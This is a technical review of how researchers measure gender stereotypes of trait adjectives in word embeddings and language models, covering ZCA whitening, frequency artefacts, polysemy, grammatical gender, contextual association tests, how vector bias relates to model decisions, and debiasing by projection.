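In some embeddings, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarities. This distorts a gender score when the male terms lie closer to the center of the cone than the female terms, or the reverse. If it raised every similarity by the same amount, the score would not change, because the increase would cancel when the similarities to male and female terms were subtracted.

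Ono and colleagues propose ZCA whitening as a correction. They take a large sample of vectors, calculate its average μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction, and transform every vector x:

z = Σ^(−1/2) · (x − μ)

Subtracting the average moves the centre of the vectors to zero. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches the others, so that they vary equally in all directions. ZCA changes the original vectors the least of all the transformations that do this.

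Whitening reduced the average cosine between random GloVe vectors from 0.19 to 0.04. On a standard test, the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and people's judgments rose from 0.48 to 0.59. For word2vec, whose vectors were hardly crowded together before whitening, the correlation on the same test fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66.

The association of male names with careers and female names with family fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. But in word2vec, the associations of mathematics and science with men, relative to the arts, were no longer statistically significant. In GPT-2, an early language model whose vectors nearly all point the same way, both of these effects changed sign.

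None of these tests used trait adjectives. Whitening also adds choices, such as which sample of vectors to use, and Ono and colleagues didn't test how much those choices matter. They recommend reporting the original and whitened scores together. For word2vec and similar embeddings, where the benefit of whitening is doubtful, reporting both seems better than replacing the original scores with the whitened ones.

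### What a study of trait adjectives should report

Two algorithms, three scoring rules and four lists of gender terms give 24 possible versions of a result. A researcher who tries them all and publishes only the clearest one will overstate the evidence, even without meaning to. The best protection is to choose the main version before seeing any scores, as Bhatia and Bhatia did by registering their plan, and to publish the others as checks.

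For traits in particular, a careful study would report:

- every adjective and gender term, where the lists came from, and which words the researcher dropped. Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list for one of their 18 papers, and in several others they couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment.
- separate results for pronouns, general nouns and family words, since these can disagree about the same adjective
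- the spread of scores over several training runs or, for a downloaded embedding, the result from at least one other embedding
- the correlation between two scoring rules for the trait adjectives themselves, because a figure for the whole vocabulary may be too high
- average cosines with the male and female terms for each list of traits, along with the difference between them
- a range for each adjective's score from resampling the gender terms, with no label of "masculine" or "feminine" for adjectives whose range includes zero.

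The overall male lean that Bailey and colleagues found held up under several checks of this kind, but few individual adjectives have passed a comparable test. A ranking that places "affectionate" just above "gentle" therefore deserves much less confidence than a difference between two long lists.

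## What besides a stereotype can move an adjective's score?

A gender score can stay the same across every training run, scoring rule and sensible list of gender terms and still not measure a stereotype. "Patient" was the eighth most female of the 170 traits that Charlesworth and colleagues ranked. Many people do think of women as patient, but the word is also a noun for someone in hospital, where most nurses are women, and a static embedding has only one vector for both uses. This is a problem of validity, or whether a measure captures what researchers think it does. An adjective's score can be affected by its other meanings, its frequency, its opposites, writers' habits, the subject of the text and the grammar of the language, and these problems need different remedies.

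### Words with several meanings

The vector for "tender" comes from every occurrence of that spelling, so it combines the word's use for parents with its uses in "tender meat", "legal tender" and "tender offers" for companies. "Dominant" also describes genes and political parties, and "sensitive" describes documents and instruments. The more common these other uses are, the more they affect the vector. If articles about takeovers mention mostly men, they will move "tender" towards the male terms and may hide an association between women and tenderness.

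Averaging each trait with five synonyms, as Charlesworth and colleagues did, removes less of the effect of the name "Frank" than one might expect, because their score divides the average by the standard deviation of the six values. Suppose the five synonyms are exactly neutral and "frank" alone has a male score, x, because of the name. The average is then x/6 and the standard deviation is 0.373x:

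score = (x / 6) / 0.373x = 0.45

The x cancels out, so even a slight male lean in "frank" would give the whole group a score of 0.45, well above 0.3, the researchers' highest threshold for describing effect size. Real synonyms have scores of their own, so the result would differ, but "frank" was still the third most male trait after the averaging. "Direct" was 13th and "honest" 25th, which suggests that the meaning leans male too, unless "frank" is among their synonyms.

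Averaging over synonyms also blurs distinctions that matter for stereotypes. "Bossy" leaned male, although many people associate the word with women. Its synonyms could explain this if they include words like "dictatorial", which Cejka and Eagly put on their masculine list. Synonyms can also have unrelated meanings, as when "forthcoming" describes a book or "direct" describes a flight. The researchers' overall conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with single words, so the averaging probably matters more for individual traits than for the general pattern.

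A better remedy is to use only the sentences in which the adjective describes a person, which requires a program that analyses grammar. For "frank", keeping capital letters may be enough, because the name and the adjective then get separate vectors.

### Frequent words and rare words

Frequent words tend to lean male even in text that has no meaning. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, showed this by shuffling the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no adjective could have a real association with women or men. They trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on five shuffled versions. With both methods, more frequent words leaned further towards men, and the lean was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female in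 GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram.

The gender terms differ in frequency, with "he" occurring 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" only 3.5 million. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, the same group found that frequent words have higher cosines with one another regardless of meaning. This was true of skip-gram, GloVe and fastText, and frequency was linked to similarity in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

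The effect develops during training. After one pass through the text, the program has adjusted a rare word's vector only a few times, so the vector is still near its random starting point. The program has adjusted a frequent word's vector many thousands of times, using contexts from all over the vocabulary. In shuffled text, all frequent words have much the same mixture of contexts, so training moves their vectors in similar directions. In real text, a word's contexts also depend on its meaning, but the two directions in which vectors trained on unshuffled Wikipedia varied most were still closely related to frequency.

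A small example shows how this affects a gender score. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and that one of their coordinates depends only on frequency. It is 0.6 for "he", 0.5 for "she", 0.4 for "strong" and −0.2 for "demure". This coordinate adds the following amounts to the two adjectives' scores:

strong: 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04

demure: −0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.02

"Strong" moves towards men and "demure" towards women, as the stereotypes would suggest, even if no one in the corpus is strong or demure.

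The researchers also deleted random sentences containing "he" from the real Wikipedia until about 10,000 occurrences of the word were left. The remaining sentences should describe men much as before. But in GloVe, "war" and "battle" leaned more female than "hostess", and "lioness" leaned more male than "wrestler". In fastText, all the words leaned female once "he" was rare enough. In skip-gram, the deletions mainly affected frequent words.

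GloVe gives frequent words a male lean even when it is trained on shuffled text. Caliskan and colleagues interpret the male lean of 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe as direct evidence of a masculine default, but the percentage is weak evidence unless someone compares it with the percentage from a shuffled version of the same corpus.

Whether traits lean female or male overall may also depend on word frequency. Charlesworth and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues both used fastText, and making "he" rarer in fastText shifted words of every frequency in the same direction. If words for women are relatively more common in family conversations and scripts than on the web, this could help explain why one team found that traits lean female and the other found that they lean male. It can't be the whole explanation, because occupations leaned male in the same corpora where traits leaned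 female.

Comparisons between decades have a similar weakness. If "she" became more common relative to "he" during the twentieth century, gender scores could have changed without any change in stereotypes. Measuring the gap between the scores of masculine and feminine traits avoids this problem only if the two groups of words are about equally frequent.

Word frequency can even make an embedding appear to reflect people's attitudes. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) analyzed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much more closely pleasant words were associated with typically White names than with typically Black names. The scores correlated with all five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, with absolute coefficients between 0.19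 and 0.23, though three correlations had the opposite sign from what one would expect. None of the correlations was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for how common Black names were relative to White names.

Their explanation is that people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, so frequent names end up near pleasant words. They call the original result a complete artefact. This is convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but less convincing for segregation, where it fell only from −0.19 to −0.12. A standard set of controls had also given −0.12, and the coefficient had remained significant.

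For trait adjectives, the same process would push pleasant words such as "kind" towards men, because pleasant words and male terms are both relatively frequent. But Caliskan and colleagues found that pleasant words leaned slightly towards women, so frequency is unlikely to have caused that lean and may have made it smaller.

A good check is to shuffle the corpus, train a new embedding and score the same adjectives again. If "strong" scores 0.05 in the real text and 0.04 in the shuffled text, a stereotype explains little of the score. Subtracting one score from the other would probably correct too much, because word frequency affects scores more when there is no meaning to learn. Researchers who download an embedding often don't have the corpus, but they can compare adjectives of similar frequency.

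### Opposites and negation

Opposites appear in similar contexts, so "emotional" and "unemotional" can both lean female. That pattern would show that writers discuss emotion more in connection with women, but not that they think women are emotional. Negation causes the same problem. "She was never gentle" puts "gentle" near "she", and the training program treats that pair the same way as in "she was always gentle".

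Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, separate two properties of a stereotype. Direction is whether a group ranks high or low on a dimension such as warmth. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype concerns that dimension. If people describe women as "smart", "assertive" and "warm", the direction is high for both competence and warmth, but competence is more representative because two of the three words concern competence. "Unassertive" would count towards the representativeness of competence as much as "assertive" does.

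They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to list the characteristics that people associate with various social groups, and used dictionaries to sort the answers. Women and men had similar directions for warmth, but warmth was more representative of women (effect size = 1.40, p = 0.010). The contrast between the two measures is not clear-cut, because the difference in direction only narrowly missed significance (effect size = 1.00, p = 0.056).

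Better evidence comes from all the groups together, where direction explained only 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. With SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, the figures were 4% and 3%. The study didn't test static embeddings, but the distinction between direction and representativeness matters at least as much there, since a single gender score combines the two.

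Scoring an adjective together with its opposite can separate them. Suppose "emotional" scores −0.06 and "unemotional" scores −0.04:

lean of the topic = (−0.06 + −0.04) / 2 = −0.05

lean of the direction = (−0.06 − −0.04) / 2 = −0.01

The female lean of "emotional" would then come mostly from the topic of emotion, and only slightly from the idea that women are more emotional.

Charlesworth and colleagues ranked traits from 1 (most male) to 170 (most female), and only about the first 40 leaned male. Their ranking includes several pairs of rough opposites.

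| Pair | Rank of the first word | Rank of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| strong, weak | 1 | 154 |
| tough, tender | 6 | 145 |
| intelligent, stupid | 39 | 20 |
| calm, anxious | 142 | 156 |
| warm, cold | 157 | 132 |
| patient, impatient | 163 | 107 |

The opposites for strength and toughness have very different scores, as expected if the scores reflect a belief about which gender is stronger. "Intelligent" and "stupid" both leaned male, so these texts seem to link men with the topic of intelligence more than with being intelligent. "Calm" and "anxious" both leaned female. The table can't show how common each pattern is, because these pairs are clear examples, not a representative sample, and "cold" often describes the weather. Peabody's 57 pairs of opposites would allow a proper test, though researchers would still have to consider word frequency, because "emotional" is much more common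 than "unemotional".

### Writers mention what is unexpected

A writer who finds assertiveness unusual in women and expected in men may write "an assertive woman" but not "an assertive man". The stereotype that men are more assertive would then put "assertive" near "woman". This happens with occupations, as in "male nurse", but there is little direct evidence that it happens with traits.

The best available evidence comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a program's grammatical analysis of 3.5 million digitised books to see which adjectives modify words such as "prince" and "princess". In these books, "effeminate" described only men, although people rate it as a highly feminine adjective. The researchers attribute this to reporting bias, the difference between how often writers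 mention something and how common it is. But "effeminate" is a poor test because it means that a man seems like a woman, so nobody would use it for a woman, however feminine she was.

The adjectives that writers attach to women and men in these books usually fit the stereotypes. If writers mostly mentioned what surprised them, the adjectives would tend to contradict the stereotypes instead. "Gentle", "charming" and "romantic" were characteristic of women, and "brave", "ambitious" and "rational" of men. The results had a correlation of 0.59 with an older classification of 63 adjectives as stereotypically male or female. Hoyle and colleagues also cite a 1974 study in which parents, within a day of the birth, described daughters as "beautiful", "pretty" or "cute" far more often than sons. People clearly mention what they expect as well as what surprises them. Selective mention may weaken the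 match between text and stereotypes, but it doesn't seem to reverse it for most traits.

No formula can correct for selective mention, because "assertive woman" adds the same amount to a count whatever the writer's reason for using it. The most useful check is to read a sample of the sentences. Phrases such as "surprisingly assertive" or "assertive for a woman" show that the writer saw the woman as an exception. It may also help to compare phrases such as "an assertive woman" with sentences such as "she was assertive", which draw less attention to her gender.

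### War, sport and other subjects

"Defensive" was the 11th most male trait in Charlesworth and colleagues' ranking. The word can describe a touchy person, but also a football player, a wall or a weapon. If texts about war and sport mention men more often than women, "defensive" will share contexts with "he" even if those texts never describe a man's character. "Brave" and "aggressive" may lean male partly for the same reason.

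The subjects of these texts are gendered, so a male score for "defensive" reflects a real pattern in who writers cover, but it isn't evidence that people think men are touchier than women. Researchers could separate the effect of subject from that of stereotype by comparing texts on the same subject, such as reports on women's and men's football. If "aggressive" were still more closely associated with the men, the subject would be a less likely explanation.

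Looking only at adjectives that modify a person excludes descriptions of walls and weapons, but a text's subject matter can still affect the scores. "Feudal", "financial" and "ecclesiastical" were among the adjectives most characteristic of male nouns in the books Hoyle and colleagues studied. They probably come from phrases such as "feudal lord", which describe a man's position or period rather than his personality.

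### Counting adjectives instead of comparing vectors

Hoyle and colleagues worked with about 37 million pairs of a noun and an adjective. Simply comparing the adjectives for "king" and "queen" would say as much about royalty as about gender, so they used many pairs of nouns and a model that separates the influences on a writer's choice. Leaving out the part that deals with positive and negative meanings, the model is:

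P(adjective | noun) ∝ exp(m + a_gender + a_number + a_noun)

The term m reflects how common the adjective is overall. The other three terms adjust for whether the noun is male or female, whether it is singular or plural, and which pair it belongs to. "Royal" is common with both "king" and "queen", so the term for that pair can account for this instead of the term for gender.

Positive adjectives for women referred to their bodies more often than positive adjectives for men did. Overall, the adjectives for women were not significantly more positive or more negative than those for men, though men had more neutral ones. These results do not support the "women are wonderful" effect.

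Some adjectives that leaned female in embeddings were characteristic of men in Hoyle and colleagues' study of books. "Weak" and "careless" leaned strongly female in Charlesworth and colleagues' ranking, but in the books they were among the negative adjectives most characteristic of men. "Maternal" was the most female adjective of the 1980s and 1990s in the historical embeddings, but in the books it was one of the neutral adjectives most characteristic of male nouns, presumably because of phrases such as "maternal uncle". The studies used different texts as well as different methods, and either could explain the differences. But "maternal uncle" shows that an adjective can modify a word for a man without describing him.

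Direct counting doesn't match people's beliefs much better than embeddings do. Its correlation with Williams and Best's ratings of 300 adjectives was 0.33, while Garg and colleagues' embedding scores correlated at about 0.31 with ratings of 230 of the same words. The indirect way embeddings work is therefore probably not the main reason for the weak match.

A simpler method counts how often an adjective appears within a few words of the gender terms, whether or not it modifies them. In Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, the score is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. With positive scores for men, it is:

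score = log [P(adjective | near male terms) / P(adjective | near female terms)]

Suppose there are 30 million words near the male terms and 10 million near the female terms, and that "gentle" makes up 450 of the first group and 300 of the second. "Gentle" occurs near men more often, but it is twice as likely near women, so its score is log(0.5), or −0.69. The 95% confidence interval depends mainly on the two counts:

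−0.69 ± 1.96 × √(1/450 + 1/300) = −0.84 to −0.55

"Gentle" is between 1.7 and 2.3 times as likely to appear near the female terms as near the male ones. A cosine score can't be interpreted this directly. In shuffled text, PMI scores also showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though they leaned slightly male at every frequency level.

The researchers tested the PMI method on occupations in Wikipedia, not traits. The PMI scores correlated at 0.69 with the proportion of women in each job, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. The PMI correlation rose to 0.79 when the researchers gave less weight to occupations with uncertain scores.

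The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent evidence. A biography that calls its subject gentle ten times counts as much as ten biographies that each do so once. Like an embedding, the method ignores negation and can link an adjective to the wrong person. Counting modifiers avoids linking adjectives to the wrong person but needs more text, because it ignores most of the sentences that describe a person's character.

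When there is enough text, counting modifiers is the better way to find out how writers describe women and men, and adding confidence intervals would improve it. An embedding is more useful for small corpora or for associations that writers don't state directly. If an adjective has a strong score in an embedding but the counts don't clearly lean toward women or men, its score may come from one of the other causes in this section.

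### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, an ambitious man is "ambicioso" and an ambitious woman is "ambiciosa". The adjective also has to match nouns for things, so an ambitious plan is "un plan ambicioso" and an ambitious goal is "una meta ambiciosa". Even in sentences about goals, then, "ambiciosa" appears near words such as "una" and "la", which also appear near "mujer" (woman). Its score would lean female even if Spanish speakers had no beliefs about ambition and gender.

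*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) shows how large this effect can be. On an Italian axis from "she" to "he", the feminine noun for "soup" scored −0.079 and the masculine noun for "century" scored 0.073. On the equivalent English axis, "nurse" scored −0.10 and "manager" scored 0.06. Grammatical gender alone can therefore move an Italian noun nearly as far toward "she" as a well-known stereotype moves "nurse" in English.

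They also compared pairs of nouns for things. In Italian, the average cosine was 0.442 for pairs with the same grammatical gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. For the English translations of the same pairs, the gap was only 0.009. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the gender axis reduced the excess over English by just 17%. Changing the text before training worked much better. Putting all the context words into the feminine form, while leaving the nouns themselves unchanged, gave feminine and masculine nouns the same kinds of neighbours and removed 92% of the excess in Italian. In German, replacing the context words with their dictionary forms removed all of it.

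Studies of trait adjectives can't simply copy the Italian method, because it also merges the context words "lui" (he) and "lei" (she). This does no harm in a comparison of nouns such as "soup" and "century", but in a study of stereotypes it would remove evidence about which adjectives appear near "he" and which near "she". Researchers would need to keep the pronouns separate and change only the articles and adjectives.

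Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, correct the axis instead of the text. They first find the usual gender axis, d, from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre". They then use about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns to find a second direction, g, that best separates the two grammatical classes. In Spanish, the cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so the ordinary gender axis was partly measuring grammar. Subtracting the shared part leaves an axis at right angles to g:

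corrected axis = d − 0.389 g

On the corrected axis, most Spanish nouns for things were close to zero, while the masculine and feminine forms of occupations were still on opposite sides. Gonen and colleagues found that removing a direction barely helped in Italian, but that isn't a strong objection to this method. They removed the ordinary gender axis and then measured the similarity between nouns, which depends on every direction in the space, whereas a gender score depends only on the position along one axis.

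Zhou and colleagues measure bias in an occupation by comparing how far its two forms are from zero. For traits, averaging the two scores would be more useful, because the average shows which gender the trait leans towards. If "ambicioso" scored 0.10 and "ambiciosa" −0.06, the average would be 0.02, a slight male lean. However, zero may not be neutral. The feminine forms of occupations were generally further from zero than the masculine forms, perhaps because Spanish also uses masculine forms for mixed groups and people in general. Comparing the average for "ambitious" with those of other adjectives is therefore safer than interpreting it by itself.

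The nouns used to define the grammatical direction can have gendered associations of their own. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, point out that Spanish writers often link the moon ("luna", feminine) with softness and emotion, and the sun ("sol", masculine) with strength and dominance. Subtracting a direction based on such nouns could remove part of the stereotype along with the grammar. Xiao and Li put nearly 6,000 nouns in each of Spanish and French into neutral sentences that only mention or describe the thing named. These sentences gave a purer grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia. The simplest method, subtracting the average vector for feminine nouns from the average for masculine nouns, worked better than two more complex methods.

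None of these corrections has yet been tested directly on trait adjectives. The simplest option for a new study is to reduce every word to its dictionary form (lemmatisation), as Smirnov did with Russian adjectives and nouns. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) also suggests this correction. Gonen and colleagues object that full lemmatisation also removes number and tense, but this matters little for a study of whether ambition is associated with men.

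## Do trait associations predict how language models behave?

The strength of an association in a model's vectors predicts the model's behaviour poorly. Language models associate women with warmth and men with competence, much as static embeddings do, and some also treat women and men differently when they recommend jobs or assign blame. But researchers who have measured both associations and behaviour have mostly found a weak or changeable link between them.

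### Testing words inside sentences

A language model's vector for "gentle" depends on the sentence the word appears in, so researchers have to supply sentences before they can measure the word's associations.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which Chandler May and colleagues published in 2019, puts each trait and gender term into a plain template sentence, such as "This person is gentle" or "This is a woman". The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT. Abdullah X (2026) notes in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* that May and colleagues found such tests sensitive to assumptions that don't hold for every model.

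The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan published in 2021, uses real sentences from a corpus. In each round, the program picks a random sentence for every word and calculates a WEAT effect size from the words' vectors in those sentences. It then combines the rounds in a weighted average:

combined effect = Σ(v_i · d_i) / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + τ²)

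Here d_i is the effect size in round i, V_i is its uncertainty, and τ² is how much the effect varies between sets of sentences. Three equally certain rounds with effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 give a combined effect of 0.6. The spread is also worth reporting because it shows how much the association depends on context.

Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, applied both ideas to twelve language models. They put 100 female and 100 male names into templates such as "This is Mary" and averaged each name's vectors. They averaged each trait word's vectors over five gender-neutral sentences. They then placed the names on axes for warmth and competence, as Fraser and colleagues had done with social groups.

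In nearly all the models, female names were closer to warmth and male names to competence. Results for the finer categories were less consistent. Female names were significantly closer to sociability in ten models, but male names were significantly closer to agency in only seven. With words such as "she" and "man" instead of names, only sociability showed a clear pattern, and only in seven models.

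### What the score means now

Unlike a static score, which summarises how a word is used in a corpus, a contextual score summarises how a model processes particular sentences, so the same word can get different scores from the same model. Schuster and colleagues found that GPT-2's vectors were much worse at separating the two ends of the trait scales when the words appeared in Reddit comments. In some models, the first or last layer had the opposite gender association from the layers in between. "Gentle" therefore has no single gender score in a language model, and researchers who report a score should also report the sentences and layer they used.

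Whole-sentence vectors are also a problem because "This person is gentle" and "This person is ambitious" share three of their four words, so their vectors will be alike whatever the traits mean. In some models, vectors are already close together, which adds to the similarity.

In return, the researcher can use the sentence to choose which meaning of the word to measure. A sentence about a tender father specifies the affectionate sense, while the static vector for "tender" also reflects its use in phrases like "tender steak" and "tender offer".

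### Job postings and job recommendations

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) used the same texts to measure both associations and behaviour. They wrote 40 job postings with the help of a language model, half using agentic words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half using communal words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

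They first ran WEAT on two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The agentic postings were more closely associated with the male terms than the communal postings were, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for job titles and descriptions. The paper adds that the communal postings must "by construction" lie closer to the female terms than to the male ones, but that doesn't follow from a WEAT effect size, since both groups of postings could be closer to the male terms.

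The researchers then asked six small chat models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt described the candidate only by gender.

| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of posting was significant for women but not for men, and the researchers interpret this as agentic language penalising women. But on average, women scored only 0.13 below men for agentic jobs and 0.42 above them for communal jobs, which suggests that the models mainly steered women towards communal work. This pattern still fits the stereotype. Because the researchers tested women and men separately, their results don't show that the effect of the wording differs between them.

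Kitahara and Yamaguchi caution that the embedding models are not the chat models that rated the candidates. They call the WEAT results "indirect representational evidence" and say they don't establish a cause. Their other results give another reason for caution. Job titles alone had effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45 in the embedding models, but when the chat models saw only the titles, the wording had no significant effect on the ratings. Descriptions alone did affect the ratings for women, although they had the smallest effect size in Gemma-embedding.

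The results also depended on the task. When the same chat models played job seekers and rated their own interest in postings, female personas scored agentic postings (8.35) almost the same as communal ones (8.47).

### Personas in English and Hindi

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write short texts, such as lesson plans, in the role of a working professional in India. The prompts varied the professional's gender, job and personality. The nine personality traits included agreeableness, openness and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others).

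The researchers scored the 23,400 texts with a separate embedding model. They averaged the vectors of about 200 words stereotypical of men, such as "ambitious", and did the same for women with words such as "nurturing". Each sentence's score was its cosine similarity to the male average minus its cosine similarity to the female average, and each text took the score furthest from zero. A text whose sentences scored 0.05, 0.04 and −0.06 would count as female-leaning, although its average score is slightly male.

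Texts leaned more towards the male stereotype when the persona was a man, and several personality traits had larger effects than the persona's gender. Machiavellianism and psychopathy shifted texts towards the male stereotype, more strongly in English than in Hindi. When the prompt specified no personality, Hindi texts leaned more towards the male stereotype than English texts in five of the six models.

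According to the paper's introduction, prosocial traits tend to weaken stereotyping. But in its results, agreeableness and honesty-humility moved texts towards the male side about as much as the manipulative traits did. Each trait had a high and a low version, so this discrepancy could arise if the results combine agreeable and disagreeable personas. A move towards the male side also doesn't always mean more stereotyping, and can mean less when the text is by a female persona.

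This study can't show whether embeddings predict behaviour, because its measure of behaviour is an embedding score. Three annotators judged the text with a personality to be more stereotyped than the one without in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the general finding, but the paper doesn't report how often their judgements matched the score.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) shows more simply that prompts matter. For each prompt, a language model wrote 400 career essays for women and 400 for men, and the researchers scored how agentic the language was. With a neutral prompt, the averages were 0.591 for women and 0.610 for men, not a significant difference. With a deliberately biased prompt, the women's average fell to 0.288, while the men's hardly changed. A prompt doesn't alter what a model learned in training, so an association test with fixed templates would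 have given the same result in both cases.

### Comparing vectors with behaviour

Researchers call bias in a model's vectors intrinsic and bias in its performance on a task extrinsic. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two in hundreds of trained models. According to Abdullah X's summary, they found no reliable correlation across settings, so an embedding with weaker gender associations did not dependably lead to a fairer application.

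*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that these early studies mainly used static embeddings and tasks such as detecting toxic comments or working out whom a pronoun refers to. It also reviews later work on language models, where the results are mixed. Some researchers found negligible correlations after further training, and others found stronger ones when they used prompts or asked for summaries.

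Mismatched measurements may explain part of the disagreement. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier researchers used different metrics for the two kinds of bias, and it uses matching ones instead. With these metrics, occupations kept the same direction of gender bias however the model was prompted. This comparison is fairer, but it shows that a model behaves similarly in the two settings. It does not show that distances between vectors predict the model's behaviour in either one.

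### Asking for associations instead of measuring them

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, used prompts instead of vectors, partly because companies often don't give access to the vectors. They gave a chat model a list of words and told it to write one of two names or labels after each. To calculate the score, they took the proportion of each of the two sets of words that got the stereotypical label, added the two proportions and subtracted 1.

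In one test, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities words and "boy" after five of seven science words:

score = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. In 98% of the ambiguous cases on a standard test of explicit bias, GPT-4 had correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. Yet the eight models in the study showed 19 of 21 stereotypes, including an association between women and words for powerlessness.

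The researchers also gave the models decision tasks. In one, a model described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models tended to choose men for career workshops and leadership roles. The prompted word associations predicted these decisions better than embedding scores did.

This is useful evidence that a model's answers predict its decisions better than its vectors do. But Bai and colleagues say they tailored the decisions to the associations, so the two tests share much of their content. For example, pairing Julia with "wedding" in a list is not very different from assigning her the wedding workshop. The relationship between associations and decisions also weakened when they compared models, because larger models had stronger associations but not more biased decisions.

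Later researchers have kept using the word test. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average gender score of 0.40 on a medical version of the test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of the associations.

### Strong associations, small effects

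Abdullah X tested the link in eight more recent models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class instead of gender. When the prompt required the models to guess a person's university or school, seven of the eight gave significantly more prestigious guesses for elite surnames than for common ones. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 percentage points.

The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's evidence stayed the same while the surname changed. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was negligible by a standard set in advance. Only Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by a statistically detectable amount, and its association was among the weakest.

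Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation is weak evidence either way. Gemini's result is better evidence, because its association was very strong but had almost no effect on its decisions.

These applicants came with detailed evidence, while the recruitment study specified only each candidate's gender. A model may rely on an association mainly when it has little other information. That would explain why the two results differ, although the studies also used different models and compared different groups.

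A model's behaviour can also follow a pattern that a gender score doesn't capture. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave four models 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and changed only the genders of the two people. The verdict changed in 5% to 19% of comparisons, and about two thirds to three quarters of the changes favoured women.

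Making the writer who described the conflict a woman lowered the odds of blaming the writer by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. Some embeddings place pleasant words slightly closer to women, which fits the direction of both changes. But nobody could have predicted from the scores for "kind" or "reasonable" that the other person's gender would matter more than the writer's.

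### Trying to remove the associations

If gender lies along one axis, removing that part of each vector should remove the association. This is what Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. With b as a gender axis of length 1, the new vector is:

w′ = w − (w · b) b

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "gentle" was at (0.3, 0.9), the axis was (0.707, −0.707) and the dot product was −0.424. Subtracting −0.424 times the axis moves "gentle" to (0.6, 0.6). Its dot product with both "man" and "woman" is now 0.84, so its gender score is zero. The method does not change words such as "she" and "brother", because gender is part of their meaning.

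A real embedding has hundreds of other directions, and gender affects those too. Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) note in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* that Bolukbasi's axis captured only 60% of the variation among the differences between ten pairs of gender terms. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that words still cluster by their old gender associations after the axis is removed. "Gentle" may be equally close to "he" and "she" but still have "tender", "affectionate" and "nurse" as neighbours. The method sets the word's gender score to zero, but a program can still recover the association from those neighbours.

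It is less clear how far apart such words should be. "Gentle" and "tender" should be neighbours in any embedding, since they mean similar things. George and colleagues raised this objection and tested specific links between stereotypes instead. Their example is "handsome" and "engineer", which can become associated because writers use both mostly for men, even if nobody thinks engineers are especially handsome.

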